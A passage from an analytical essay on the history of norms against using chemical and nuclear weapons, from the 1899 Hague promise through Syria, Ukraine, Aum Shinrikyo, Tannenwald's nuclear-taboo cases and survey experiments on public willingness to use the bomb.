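At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, states promised not to use shells that spread asphyxiating gases. Nobody had yet developed such shells, and according to Price and Tannenwald, the delegates agreed largely because they thought the promise unimportant. It bound the signatories only in wars among themselves. The United States rejected it, but *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo* (Price 1995) quotes an American delegate who noticed "a certain disposition" at the conference to attach odium to his country's position.

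States broke the promise during the First World War. In April 1915, German troops released chlorine from cylinders in their trenches. Germany argued that this was no more cruel than shattering soldiers with guns and howitzers. Both sides were soon firing gas shells. By a common estimate, gas killed about 90,000 people during the war.

Bunk's *The International Chemical Weapons Taboo* points out that other weapons people first condemned, from the crossbow to firearms, gradually became ordinary. Price and Tannenwald attribute the lasting taboo on gas partly to luck. After the First World War, lobbyists in Britain and the United States wildly exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, to win tariffs for chemical companies and save the chemical warfare departments. Opponents of gas repeated the same predictions, and the public demanded a ban. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22,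 a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on first use. The delegates accepted it because they thought it repeated older promises and would change little.

That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Most states that joined the protocol reserved the right to use gas against anyone who broke it, so in practice it was a promise not to use gas first. States could still make and store gas. Some people still disputed that gas was especially cruel. In the United States Senate, David Reed complained that the protocol would force Americans to blow up or bayonet "the next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding it for an hour and disarming it.

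Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935–36, and Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. Italy claimed that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation. Price and Tannenwald infer that the norm applied mainly to wars among states that regarded one another as civilized. But neither Ethiopia nor China could respond with gas, so fear of retaliation would also explain the pattern.

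### Why armies held back in the Second World War

No army in Europe used gas as a regular battlefield weapon from 1939 to 1945, although several had large stocks and many people had expected the war to begin with gas. Conscience is a poor explanation for Germany's restraint, since its government murdered millions of people with gas in its camps.

Price and Tannenwald report that nearly all scholars give the same three reasons why states did not use gas. Each side warned the other that it would retaliate. Governments and the public detested gas, and the Geneva Protocol reinforced that feeling. The armed forces were also not prepared to use it. Scholars disagree about how much each reason mattered.

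Fear of retaliation explains the European case well. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to work out whether gas attacks on Germany would be worthwhile, and he dismissed the moral objection. They advised against the attacks, partly because Germany would retaliate with gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its chemical experts told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too. In the decision rule $B < K + pS + M$, Churchill's internalized cost $M$ was close to zero, and the expected sanction $pS$ was enough to stop him.

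Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint in the Pacific. According to Price and Tannenwald, gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and the United States had no retaliation to fear. The second claim is slightly too strong, because Japan could have used more gas on America's Chinese allies, though it could hardly have reached American cities. Price and Tannenwald also list later wars, including those in Korea, Algeria and Vietnam, in which no one used lethal gas even though retaliation in kind was not a concern. The United States was less restrained in Vietnam than the list suggests. As Price notes, it used riot-control agents and defoliants there and maintained that this was not chemical warfare.

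Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders feared gas more than other terrible forms of retaliation. The prospect of retaliation did not stop leaders from burning cities or sinking merchant ships. They argue that two decades of treaties and speeches had set gas apart, so that using it would cross a line everyone recognized. Fear of retaliation then helped to maintain this norm.

Some writers think armies didn't use gas because they found it useless. Wind can blow it back, it burdens supply lines, and an army advancing as fast as Germany's did in 1940 doesn't want to contaminate ground it is about to cross. Price and Tannenwald reply that military staffs often judged gas favorably and never agreed that it had no advantage in any circumstances. The Pacific war again fits the uselessness explanation poorly. But in Europe, the low military value of gas probably made restraint easier, because no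 commander gave up a likely victory by not using it.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the lack of preparation to the culture of each armed service. In his book *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), he compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that states had hoped to limit, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Retaliation was possible in all three, and states had signed rules on submarines as well as on gas, but only the restraint on gas lasted. Legro traces this difference to officers' beliefs about how to win wars. The German navy believed in submarine raiding and the British air force in bombing, so each prepared for that kind of warfare and pressed to do more of it, while no major army considered gas central to how it would fight.

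Price responds that armies might have developed such an idea if the law and public disgust had not discouraged them. He cites a German account in which legal restraints were at least part of the reason that spending on chemical weapons had a low priority. This argument has limits, because Legro's comparison shows that the rules on submarines did not discourage the German navy. A legal ban seems to have worked best where officers already had little enthusiasm for the weapon. Poor preparation also explains less after about 1943, when Britain and the United States had plenty of gas and still did not use it.

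Some officers found gas repugnant. When British commanders discussed gassing a German landing force in 1940, Major General Henderson objected that some of the British would begin to wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill's government still prepared to use gas against a landing.

The restraint later strengthened the norm, whatever its cause. Price describes a 1990 Senate hearing on Iraq where someone remarked that chemical weapons must be reprehensible, since even Hitler had not used them. Nobody present knew why he had not. The restraint had begun largely out of prudence, but it had become a moral precedent.

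### General Marshall's proposal

Dolan (2013) argues in *Unthinkable and Tragic* that studies of weapons taboos overlook tragic trade-offs, in which one norm conflicts with another. His example is General George Marshall, the US Army's wartime chief of staff.

Marshall met Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Assistant Secretary John McCloy on 29 May 1945. American troops were still fighting on Okinawa, a battle that killed about 12,000 of them, and an invasion of Japan's main islands was due to follow. Arms Control Today (2015) reports that they spent much of the meeting discussing ways to end the war, including atomic bombs and gas. According to McCloy's notes, Marshall suggested using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance, away from civilians. He thought gas was no less humane than phosphorus and flamethrowers, and saw public opinion as a difficulty the government might be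 able to deal with.

So Marshall did consider breaking the taboo on gas, and he used much the same argument as the Germans had in 1915. Other restraints were weakening too. President Roosevelt, who had firmly opposed gas and publicly promised in 1943 not to use it first, had died in April. Price adds that racist propaganda against the Japanese had made gas more acceptable to much of the American public.

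The government never acted on the proposal, and Japan surrendered in August, before the invasion for which gas might have seemed most useful. Nobody can say whether the norm would have survived that invasion. But the episode does show that a general who wanted to use gas needed the president to approve it and others to move the supplies, and any of them might have objected.

### Iraq, the Convention and the inspectors

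Iraq used gas against Iranian troops for much of the war of 1980–88. In March 1988 its forces gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq, and killed several thousand civilians. Foreign governments did little to punish Iraq. Price and Tannenwald note that Iraq admitted to using gas only in the last year of the war, and then claimed to support the general rule against it while pleading self-defense. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics that they lived on "a civilized continent". Three years later American officers expected Iraq to use gas against them, perhaps from the first hour of the Gulf War. Iraq did not use it, which again is consistent with fear of retaliation.

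The 1993 Convention, in force since 1997, extended the norm against using chemical weapons to developing them. Its members may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any stockpiles they have. Some Arab governments objected that they would have to renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept its nuclear ones. Price and Tannenwald stress that these governments disputed who might possess such weapons but did not defend using them. Today Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it.

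The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance through declarations and inspections. Members declare their weapons, former weapons plants and the industrial sites that handle listed chemicals. Inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit a sample of the industrial sites each year. A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none is known to have done so. Chlorine is too common for inspectors to track, which leaves a gap in the system.

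C&EN's *Chemical weapons agency gets budget for year ahead* (2022) reported that the American ambassador had told the agency's members that the United States was on course to finish destroying its stockpile by the end of 2023. It finished in July 2023, completing the destruction of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that member states had declared.

The OPCW achieved this with a budget that is now about $91 million a year. Bostrom's surveillance collars, at $140 a person, would cost roughly 12,000 times as much. Even so, the OPCW's members have left it short of money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the OPCW lacked a quarter of its budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full, and that it planned to pause operational work in December 2026.

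### Syria

Syria shows how much a determined member can hide from this system. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,400 people by the most widely quoted count. Syria joined the Convention a few weeks later, and an international operation destroyed the chemicals it declared, but the attacks continued. In a 2019 study, the Global Public Policy Institute, a think tank in Berlin, counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war, around nine in ten of them after Ghouta. It attributed about 98 per cent of the attacks to the government and the rest to the Islamic State.

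OPCW investigators have attributed far fewer attacks, because they work case by case and to a stricter standard. By January 2026, according to Defence24, they had issued five reports that named the perpetrators in seven cases. In the fifth, which concerns the town of Kafr Zeita, they found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force dropped a chlorine cylinder on 1 October 2016. Alwakeel News' *تقرير صادم عما ارتكبه الأسد في حماة عام 2016* lists their evidence, including interviews, samples, satellite images and computer modelling, and says they identified 35 injured people. The finding came more than nine years after the attack and more than a year after President Bashar al-Assad fell, so it cannot have deterred him.

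In May 2026, with help from Syria's new government, OPCW experts found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Inspectors had raised 26 problems with Syria's declaration, and 19 were still open that summer. OPCW members had suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them on 9 July 2026. According to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria now holds 18 suspects, some of them senior officers.

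### Ukraine, poisonings and Sudan

In Ukraine the norm is under strain over tear gas, where its boundary is least certain. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare. OPCW (2024) confirmed the tear gas CS in a grenade and soil from a Ukrainian trench, OPCW (2025) found it in further samples in February 2025, and the OPCW found it again in June 2025. The OPCW did not identify who used it in any of these reports. Its inspectors had no mandate to find out where the grenades came from, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

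The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports that two Dutch intelligence services and a German one jointly concluded that Russian troops use both tear gas and chloropicrin as standard practice. Chloropicrin is a choking agent that can kill in enclosed spaces, and the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids any use of it in war. Russian troops use these chemicals mainly to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of cover and then shoot them. By July 2025, Ukraine had attributed at least three deaths directly to the chemicals.

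The highest totals come from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026) cites foreign ministry figures of 30 November 2026 that put the total at 14,189 cases since February 2023, with 3,664 soldiers seeking medical help. Polskie Radio reported in 2025 that the Dutch services' own investigations had found "thousands" of incidents. Ukraine's earlier totals were about 9,000 in July 2025 and, according to Ukraine (2026), over 12,500 in March 2026. If the totals are comparable, they imply roughly 400 new cases a month between those dates and about 200 a month from then to November. Online.ua's *The Ministry of Defense has named the number of chemical munitions* might lead one to expect faster growth, since it describes a rapid rise from 2024 and a consistently high level in the first half of 2026.

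State operatives have also poisoned individuals with nerve agents. North Korean agents are widely believed to have arranged the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the ruler's half-brother, at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017. Britain blames Russian agents for the 2018 attack on the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, which later killed a local woman, and Western governments blame Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. Russia denies both accusations. A poisoner who hopes to stay anonymous has less reason than an army to worry about his country's reputation.

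The evidence on Sudan is thinner. In May 2025 the United States government said that Sudan's army had used chemical weapons in 2024, but it gave few details in public, and Sudan denied the charge.

### What a violator's denial shows

Germany defended its use of gas in 1915, but governments accused of using it today nearly always deny it. Assad's government said that its enemies had staged the attacks, and Russia told the Security Council that Syria had met its obligations (United Nations, *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*). Russia also accuses Ukraine of using chloropicrin twice in 2026 (RIA Novosti, 2026, *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия*). In November 2026, Russia's envoy dismissed a Ukrainian report on a tear gas attack, saying it was based on a fabricated Telegram post (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's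 own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*).

Price and Tannenwald take the fact that governments no longer openly justify using gas as a sign that the taboo has grown stronger. A government that lies about using gas at least expects others to condemn it. But it used gas when it thought it could escape blame, so it fails the secrecy test.

Denial can also slow the norm's decline by hiding how common violations are, but it can't hide them from the people who witness them. A Russian soldier whose unit regularly uses tear gas learns that his own side expects it, even if his government denies using it when it speaks in The Hague.

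Other states' reactions are better evidence of the norm than the violator's statements. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop its alleged use of chemical weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia has also lost four successive elections to the OPCW's governing council. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reports that it received 65 votes in 2023, one short of the number required, then 51 in 2025 and 46 in 2026. Some states were surely voting against the invasion as a whole. The condemnation has not stopped the attacks, but few other armies have copied them so far.

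### Aum Shinrikyo

Most of this record concerns governments, which have reputations and can suffer retaliation. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that expected an apocalyptic war, cared about neither. It had around 10,000 members in Japan, including trained scientists, and by common estimates it spent tens of millions of dollars on a chemical weapons program. In June 1994 its members released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people, one of whom died years later. On 20 March 1995 they released it on five Tokyo subway trains. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and more than 5,000 sought treatment.

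Ikuo Hayashi, one of the five men who released the sarin in Tokyo, was a heart surgeon. His medical training did not stop him, though he later confessed and expressed deep remorse. His case is a reason not to rely too heavily on professional norms, because a closed group can replace a profession's expectations with its own.

The police had a chance to stop the attack without monitoring the whole population. Neighbors of the cult's compound had complained of fumes in the summer of 1994, and investigators found chemical traces of sarin in the soil nearby. A newspaper reported the finding on New Year's Day 1995, eleven weeks before the attack. The police were reluctant to act against a religious organization, and the cult attacked when it expected a raid.

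For an organization with so much money and so many scientists, the death toll was low. A month later, in Oklahoma City, Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people with a truck bomb he had built with one accomplice. Groups that want to kill many people have probably concluded that explosives work better. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosions caused most of the deaths, and the insurgents soon stopped using chlorine. The Islamic State also used chemical weapons, but killed far more people by other means. None of these groups had moral objections to mass murder, so difficulty and poor results explain their limited use of gas better than conscience does.

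Conscience may still explain why such groups find so few chemists to help them. Hundreds of thousands of people have relevant training, and almost none have tried to make a chemical weapon. But many have no reason to want one, and nobody has measured how many would refuse if they had one. Aum recruited willing scientists and still killed far fewer people than it intended. If a future weapon were technically easy to make and use, little except the police would hold back a group like Aum.

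## Why nuclear weapons have not been used in war since 1945

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. Some leaders held back even while losing wars to enemies who had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Nuclear restraint is better evidence than restraint with poison gas that people can resist a strong temptation, because gas was often of little military use, while a nuclear weapon can destroy a city in seconds.

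The record of non-use since 1945 is much weaker evidence about technologies that become cheap. Nuclear weapons have remained expensive, and no more than nine states have owned them at the same time. The years that each state has had the bomb add up to roughly 500. Ten thousand independent owners would accumulate as many in less than three weeks. Suppose each nuclear state had a one in a thousand chance of breaking the norm each year, independently of the others. The chance of an unbroken record over those 500 years would still be about 60 per cent, so the record cannot show that violations are rare enough for the norm to hold among the many owners of a cheap weapon.

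### Owning the bomb and using it

Most states follow a norm against acquiring nuclear weapons, and governments work hard to enforce it. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts the norm's history in the magazine Asterisk. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build the bomb by the 1970s. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him that its cost might fall by a factor of two to five, which would let many more countries afford it. But since 1974 only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have joined the nuclear states, and South Africa dismantled its six warheads.

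In Robichaud's account, most states weighed the advantages and disadvantages of the bomb and decided against it. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to protect allies who went without it, so those allies had less to gain from having their own. Export controls made the bomb harder to get, and sanctions and air strikes made the consequences of being caught worse. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Robichaud still thinks a shared norm may have mattered more than any of this, because inspectors depend on states' consent and a patient cheat would probably succeed. But so many governments have tried to keep others from getting the bomb that the small number of nuclear states is weak evidence of what conviction alone can do.

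The norm against using nuclear weapons lacks comparable institutional support. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021, bans their use, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The reasons these states' leaders have not used nuclear weapons therefore show more directly whether a norm can restrain people who already have the means.

### Korea

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) examines whether practical considerations alone can explain American restraint. Tannenwald picks wars in which American leaders had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation and searches their private deliberations for what she calls "taboo talk", which includes both complaints that a prohibition stands in the way and statements that using the bomb would simply be wrong.

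She finds no sign of a taboo in 1945. Most officials who knew about the bomb assumed they would use it when it was ready, and at least 80 per cent of Americans approved afterwards. But President Truman had second thoughts. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he halted further atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. He also refused to give the military custody of the bombs.

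In November 1950 Chinese troops entered the Korean War and threatened to defeat the American-led forces. China had no nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union had little ability to strike the United States. Truman's military chiefs had practical objections to using the bomb. They wanted to save the small stockpile for Europe, saw few good targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive attack would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Diplomats were more worried about public horror, and one State Department official warned that foreigners saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". When Truman let slip that the United States was considering using it, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington.

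Truman left open the use of the bomb in some circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *Keeping a Tight Lid on Pandora's Box* notes that his administration secretly sent nuclear weapons components to the western Pacific. In April 1951 he authorized his commander in Korea to carry out an atomic strike if China launched a major air attack from outside Korea. But when his air force chief reported that only a nuclear weapon could destroy a dam on the Yalu River, Truman refused to use one. He later wrote that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

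President Eisenhower, who took office in January 1953, had no such qualms. His National Security Council discussed using nuclear weapons in Korea seven times that spring. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they had to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons. On 31 March Dulles admitted that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion", a remark that stayed secret until 1996. These talks were private, so neither man was posturing for the enemy. In May the council approved a plan to attack China if peace talks failed. American forces would drive Chinese soldiers from their positions with mustard gas and then hit them with atomic weapons.

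China accepted a truce within weeks, and nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald concedes that luck played a part. The documents support her modest claim that the emerging taboo prevented casual use of the bomb and so gave time for the war to end.

Eisenhower then spent years trying to break the taboo. In a later article on its origins, Tannenwald describes how the Eisenhower administration integrated small nuclear weapons into every armed service while Dulles argued in public that they were like any other munition. Officials had feared since 1945 that people would associate radiation with poison gas, and they had played down evidence of radiation sickness. Protest movements and scientists linked the two anyway, especially after hydrogen bomb tests spread fallout around the world. By 1958 Eisenhower conceded that perhaps two thirds of the world and half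 of Americans opposed his policy.

### Vietnam

The United States lost the Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later said that fear of Soviet or Chinese warheads had very little to do with this restraint. Officials did worry that a nuclear attack, or an invasion of North Vietnam, would bring China into the war. The military chiefs thought this risk smaller than the civilians did and argued that nuclear weapons would help stop a Chinese attack.

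Several civilians had moral objections too. McNamara later said that he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, wrote that he would not have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly to stop a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Both men served in governments whose official policy was to threaten first use.

Documents from the Vietnam War also show officials' aversion to using nuclear weapons, which matters because people recalling a lost war have reasons to present themselves as humane. In September 1967, a White House official listed seven ways to speed up progress in the war. He marked the last, laying waste to part of North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable". Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist who promoted such ideas, found State Department planners opposed even to devices that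 would have only conventional effects on the target. He recalled that anyone in the Pentagon caught thinking seriously about nuclear use would soon "find his neck in the wringer". In 1968, Washington shut down a secret military study of nuclear options for the besieged base at Khe Sanh because it feared a leak.

These reactions come close to a taboo in the strict sense, since officials resisted even the analysis. But the planners who met Cohen seem to have objected to using nuclear weapons, whereas whoever closed the Khe Sanh study was concerned about press coverage.

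The two motives are easier to tell apart in Richard Nixon's case. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and a few associates prepared Operation Duck Hook, a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes. Nixon cancelled it after huge antiwar protests that October. Tannenwald thinks he probably did not consider nuclear use wrong, and that he would have gone ahead if he could have done so secretly, as he did with the bombing of Cambodia. If she is right, Nixon fails the secrecy test, since he held back only because he expected people who thought nuclear use was wrong to find out.

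### The Gulf War of 1991

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had no nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest armies. Its troops were massed in open desert, where a small nuclear weapon might kill soldiers and few civilians. US commanders expected Iraq to use gas. Yet President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not reply with nuclear or chemical weapons even if it did. His government kept this decision secret and hinted that it might use such weapons.

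Bush's chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said "we just don't do things like that" when asked about nuclear options. Colin Powell, the senior military officer, told the defense secretary not even to think about them. Tannenwald argues that such remarks show the taboo had become part of how American leaders saw themselves and their country. In Korea, it had mostly been an obstacle that leaders factored into their calculations.

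The Gulf War is her easiest case, however, because the United States won in six weeks without needing the bomb. She answers that leaders thought of conventional weapons as the normal choice only because they had already set nuclear ones apart. That may be true, but the war still gives little idea of what Bush would have done if he had been losing.

She also points out that a taboo on one weapon can make other ways of doing similar harm look acceptable. With attention fixed on nuclear weapons, coalition forces could use fuel-air explosives, whose blast officials compared to a small nuclear explosion. They could also wreck Iraq's power and water systems, which led to many civilian deaths.

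### Reputation, retaliation and a shortage of targets

T. V. Paul argues that leaders want to protect their country's reputation, an explanation that requires fewer assumptions about conscience. The Strategist's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and seventy years of nuclear non-use* describes the result as self-deterrence. Paul's explanation fits Eisenhower and Nixon very well, and it also fits much of what Truman's diplomats said about allies and Asian opinion. It fits McNamara less well, because he insisted at a 1997 conference that world opinion had played no part and that he and his colleagues had thought using the bomb was wrong. Tannenwald herself finds his claim about world opinion too strong, given how much public opinion influenced the rest of the war.

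Fear of retaliation can explain much of the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union from the late 1950s onward without any appeal to a norm. It could also help explain American restraint toward some opponents without the bomb, such as China in the Korean War, because China had been a Soviet ally since February 1950 and the Soviet Union could attack America's European allies. But American leaders judged that the Soviet Union would not risk a global war over Korea. Fear of retaliation explains even less about Britain's restraint toward Argentina in 1982 or the Soviet Union's in Afghanistan. Nuclear arsenals also did not deter China, North Vietnam, Argentina or Iraq from fighting nuclear states, perhaps because these countries expected the norm against using nuclear weapons to hold.

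In those wars, though, leaders may have had no targets worth hitting with a nuclear weapon. Afghan guerrillas were scattered through mountains, and Britain wanted the Falkland Islands back intact. In a classified study of Vietnam completed in 1967, four American physicists concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive military advantage and that American bases would make far better targets if the other side acquired them. Powell wrote in his memoirs that he had planners examine a nuclear attack on Iraqi forces. They found that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of weapons, and he had the analysis destroyed. Powell treated using the bomb as unthinkable but still checked whether it would work, so it is hard to separate the taboo from military calculation in his case.

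Tannenwald replies that people's attitudes toward the bomb shaped their judgments about targets. In Korea, officers who wanted to use it saw plenty of targets, while those who opposed it saw few. A research group told General MacArthur in March 1951 that there were many large targets but his forces had barely trained to hit them. She suspects that earlier reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon had delayed the training. Her explanation, like Richard Price's argument about gas, is plausible but hard to test, because a lack of preparation can also mean that officers expected little from the weapon.

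Gibbons and Lieber (2018), in *How durable is the nuclear weapons taboo?*, accept that aversion to using nuclear weapons has influenced leaders, but ask how long that aversion would last under pressure. They compare the taboo with the norm against bombing cities from the air. On the first day of the Second World War, President Roosevelt appealed to the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Within a few years, British and American aircraft were burning whole cities. Gibbons and Lieber argue that a norm's durability depends on whether moral or strategic reasons support it, and conclude that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think.

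The limit on bombing civilians eroded gradually because a pilot who missed a factory could hit houses, and each side could blame the other for starting it. The norm against using nuclear weapons is clearer because a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. But small, accurate nuclear weapons could blur the line between nuclear and conventional war, especially if a first attack killed only soldiers on a remote battlefield and the war then went on much as before.

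Reputation and prudence explain most American decisions at least as well as conviction does. They are weaker explanations for why Cohen's audience refused devices with purely conventional effects, or why officials privately rejected a first use that their own policy threatened. Some leaders had internalized the norm, and those who had not still paid attention to people who had.

### What survey respondents are willing to do

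Since the 1950s, polls have generally shown that most Americans oppose using nuclear weapons first. Survey experiments test whether they keep this view when nuclear use would bring some benefit. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) had Americans read a news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria. The president could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either attack would kill about 1,000 civilians. The stated odds of success varied between groups of respondents.

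| Chance that a nuclear strike succeeds | Chance that a conventional strike succeeds | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | About 19% |
| 90% | 70% | About 39% |
| 90% | 45% | About 51% |

A taboo should not give way so easily to a difference in effectiveness. *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post on the early results, reports that most of those who still chose conventional weapons said they did so for fear of setting a precedent, not out of moral aversion. The first row of the table is less bleak, since four in five people avoided the nuclear weapon when both weapons worked equally well.

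Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a higher-stakes scenario in which Iran attacks an American warship and a ground war follows. The president can continue the invasion and lose another 20,000 soldiers, or shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear bomb on its second-largest city. About 56 per cent of respondents preferred the bomb if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48 per cent if it would kill two million. In both versions, almost 60 per cent said they would approve if the president used it.

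Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). They found that substantial numbers of people in all four countries would support nuclear strikes that promised a military advantage. In surveys of Americans and Indians described in Lawfare, between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use, even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets in those scenarios had nuclear weapons.

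Survey evidence from Russia is mixed. Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco (2023) asked Russians about a hypothetical war with NATO in the Baltic region and found them much less willing to approve a nuclear strike than a conventional one. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that the share who thought using nuclear weapons in the Ukraine war would be justified rose from 29 per cent in April 2023 to 34 per cent in June 2024, when 52 per cent thought it would not be justified. Russians may hesitate to tell a pollster what they think about the war.

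Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) ran the newest large replication of the Iran scenario, reported in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*. They surveyed 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024, with equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Respondents read that continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 Americans or, in one version, read only about political tension at home. They then chose between fighting on and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians.

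Support for the bomb rose with the number of American soldiers it would save, even among people otherwise opposed to nuclear weapons. Even 100 expected American deaths produced significant support for the larger strike. Respondents were also more eager to save 8,000 soldiers when this meant that no more would die than when it cut losses from 20,000 to 12,000.

Later in the survey, respondents saw both nuclear strikes alongside the ground war. The strike that killed 100,000 people gained support once respondents could compare it with one that killed two million. Slovic and colleagues warn that in real decisions, an adviser could make a terrible option look moderate by presenting it next to a worse one. People with punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty, were especially likely to favor nuclear strikes.

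### From the public to the president

Respondents in these experiments know that their answers have no consequences. They also know exactly what the bomb will achieve, which no president has known, and nobody warns them of a wider war or of fallout over an ally. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that such fictitious scenarios lack real political stakes and context. Before the 2016 election, they instead built an experiment around Donald Trump's actual remarks on nuclear weapons.

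The Iran scenario also makes respondents choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of their own soldiers. This is a tragic trade-off in Philip Tetlock's sense, so people who weigh it may still reject using nuclear weapons for lesser purposes. The experiments refute the claim that most people find nuclear use unthinkable under any circumstances, but they don't show that people are indifferent to it.

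*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article in International Organization, describes the evidence from this research as impressive but contested, and its theory as inadequate. One difficulty is that a norm may exist mainly in institutions and among officials. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of Cold War war games in which American officials and experts acted out crises. He found the players considerably more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than respondents in recent surveys. Games are also imperfect evidence, but the players had to argue with colleagues and face the other side's next move.

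Public willingness to use nuclear weapons matters most for leaders like Nixon, who held back because they expected outrage. If a president learned that most voters would approve, he would have one less restraint, though he might still fear the reaction of allies, and officers might object to the order. Most respondents approve only after a president has decided, or when they are asked to make the choice in a hypothetical story. They are not demanding nuclear attacks, so a leader who personally opposes them can refuse with little political damage.

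### The norm in 2026

Russia has put the norm under more strain since 2022 than any state had for decades. When President Putin invaded Ukraine, he warned that countries that interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history, and days later he put his nuclear forces on a special alert. The journalist Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that at one point in autumn 2022, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50 per cent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded its troops in Kherson. Russia withdrew from the city that November without using them.

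Russia's war in Ukraine resembles the American wars in Korea and Vietnam in that the opponent has no nuclear weapons, but Russia also faced many other pressures not to use its own. The United States had privately warned it of catastrophic consequences. China's leader, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed nuclear threats, and the G20 countries, including Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Putin's private reasons are unknown. His threats may have helped him, since Western governments delayed or limited some weapons deliveries for fear of escalation. A taboo on using nuclear weapons does not necessarily prevent a country from benefiting by threatening to use them. In November 2024, Russia widened the conditions under which its doctrine allows a nuclear response.

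In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire. Neither used a nuclear weapon, and their fear of each other's arsenals is enough to explain why. The episode still shows that nuclear states can fight each other directly without immediately using nuclear weapons.

Several agreements that accompanied the norm have lapsed or weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. In 2023, Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests. In October 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, although his energy secretary said the tests then planned would not involve a nuclear explosion.

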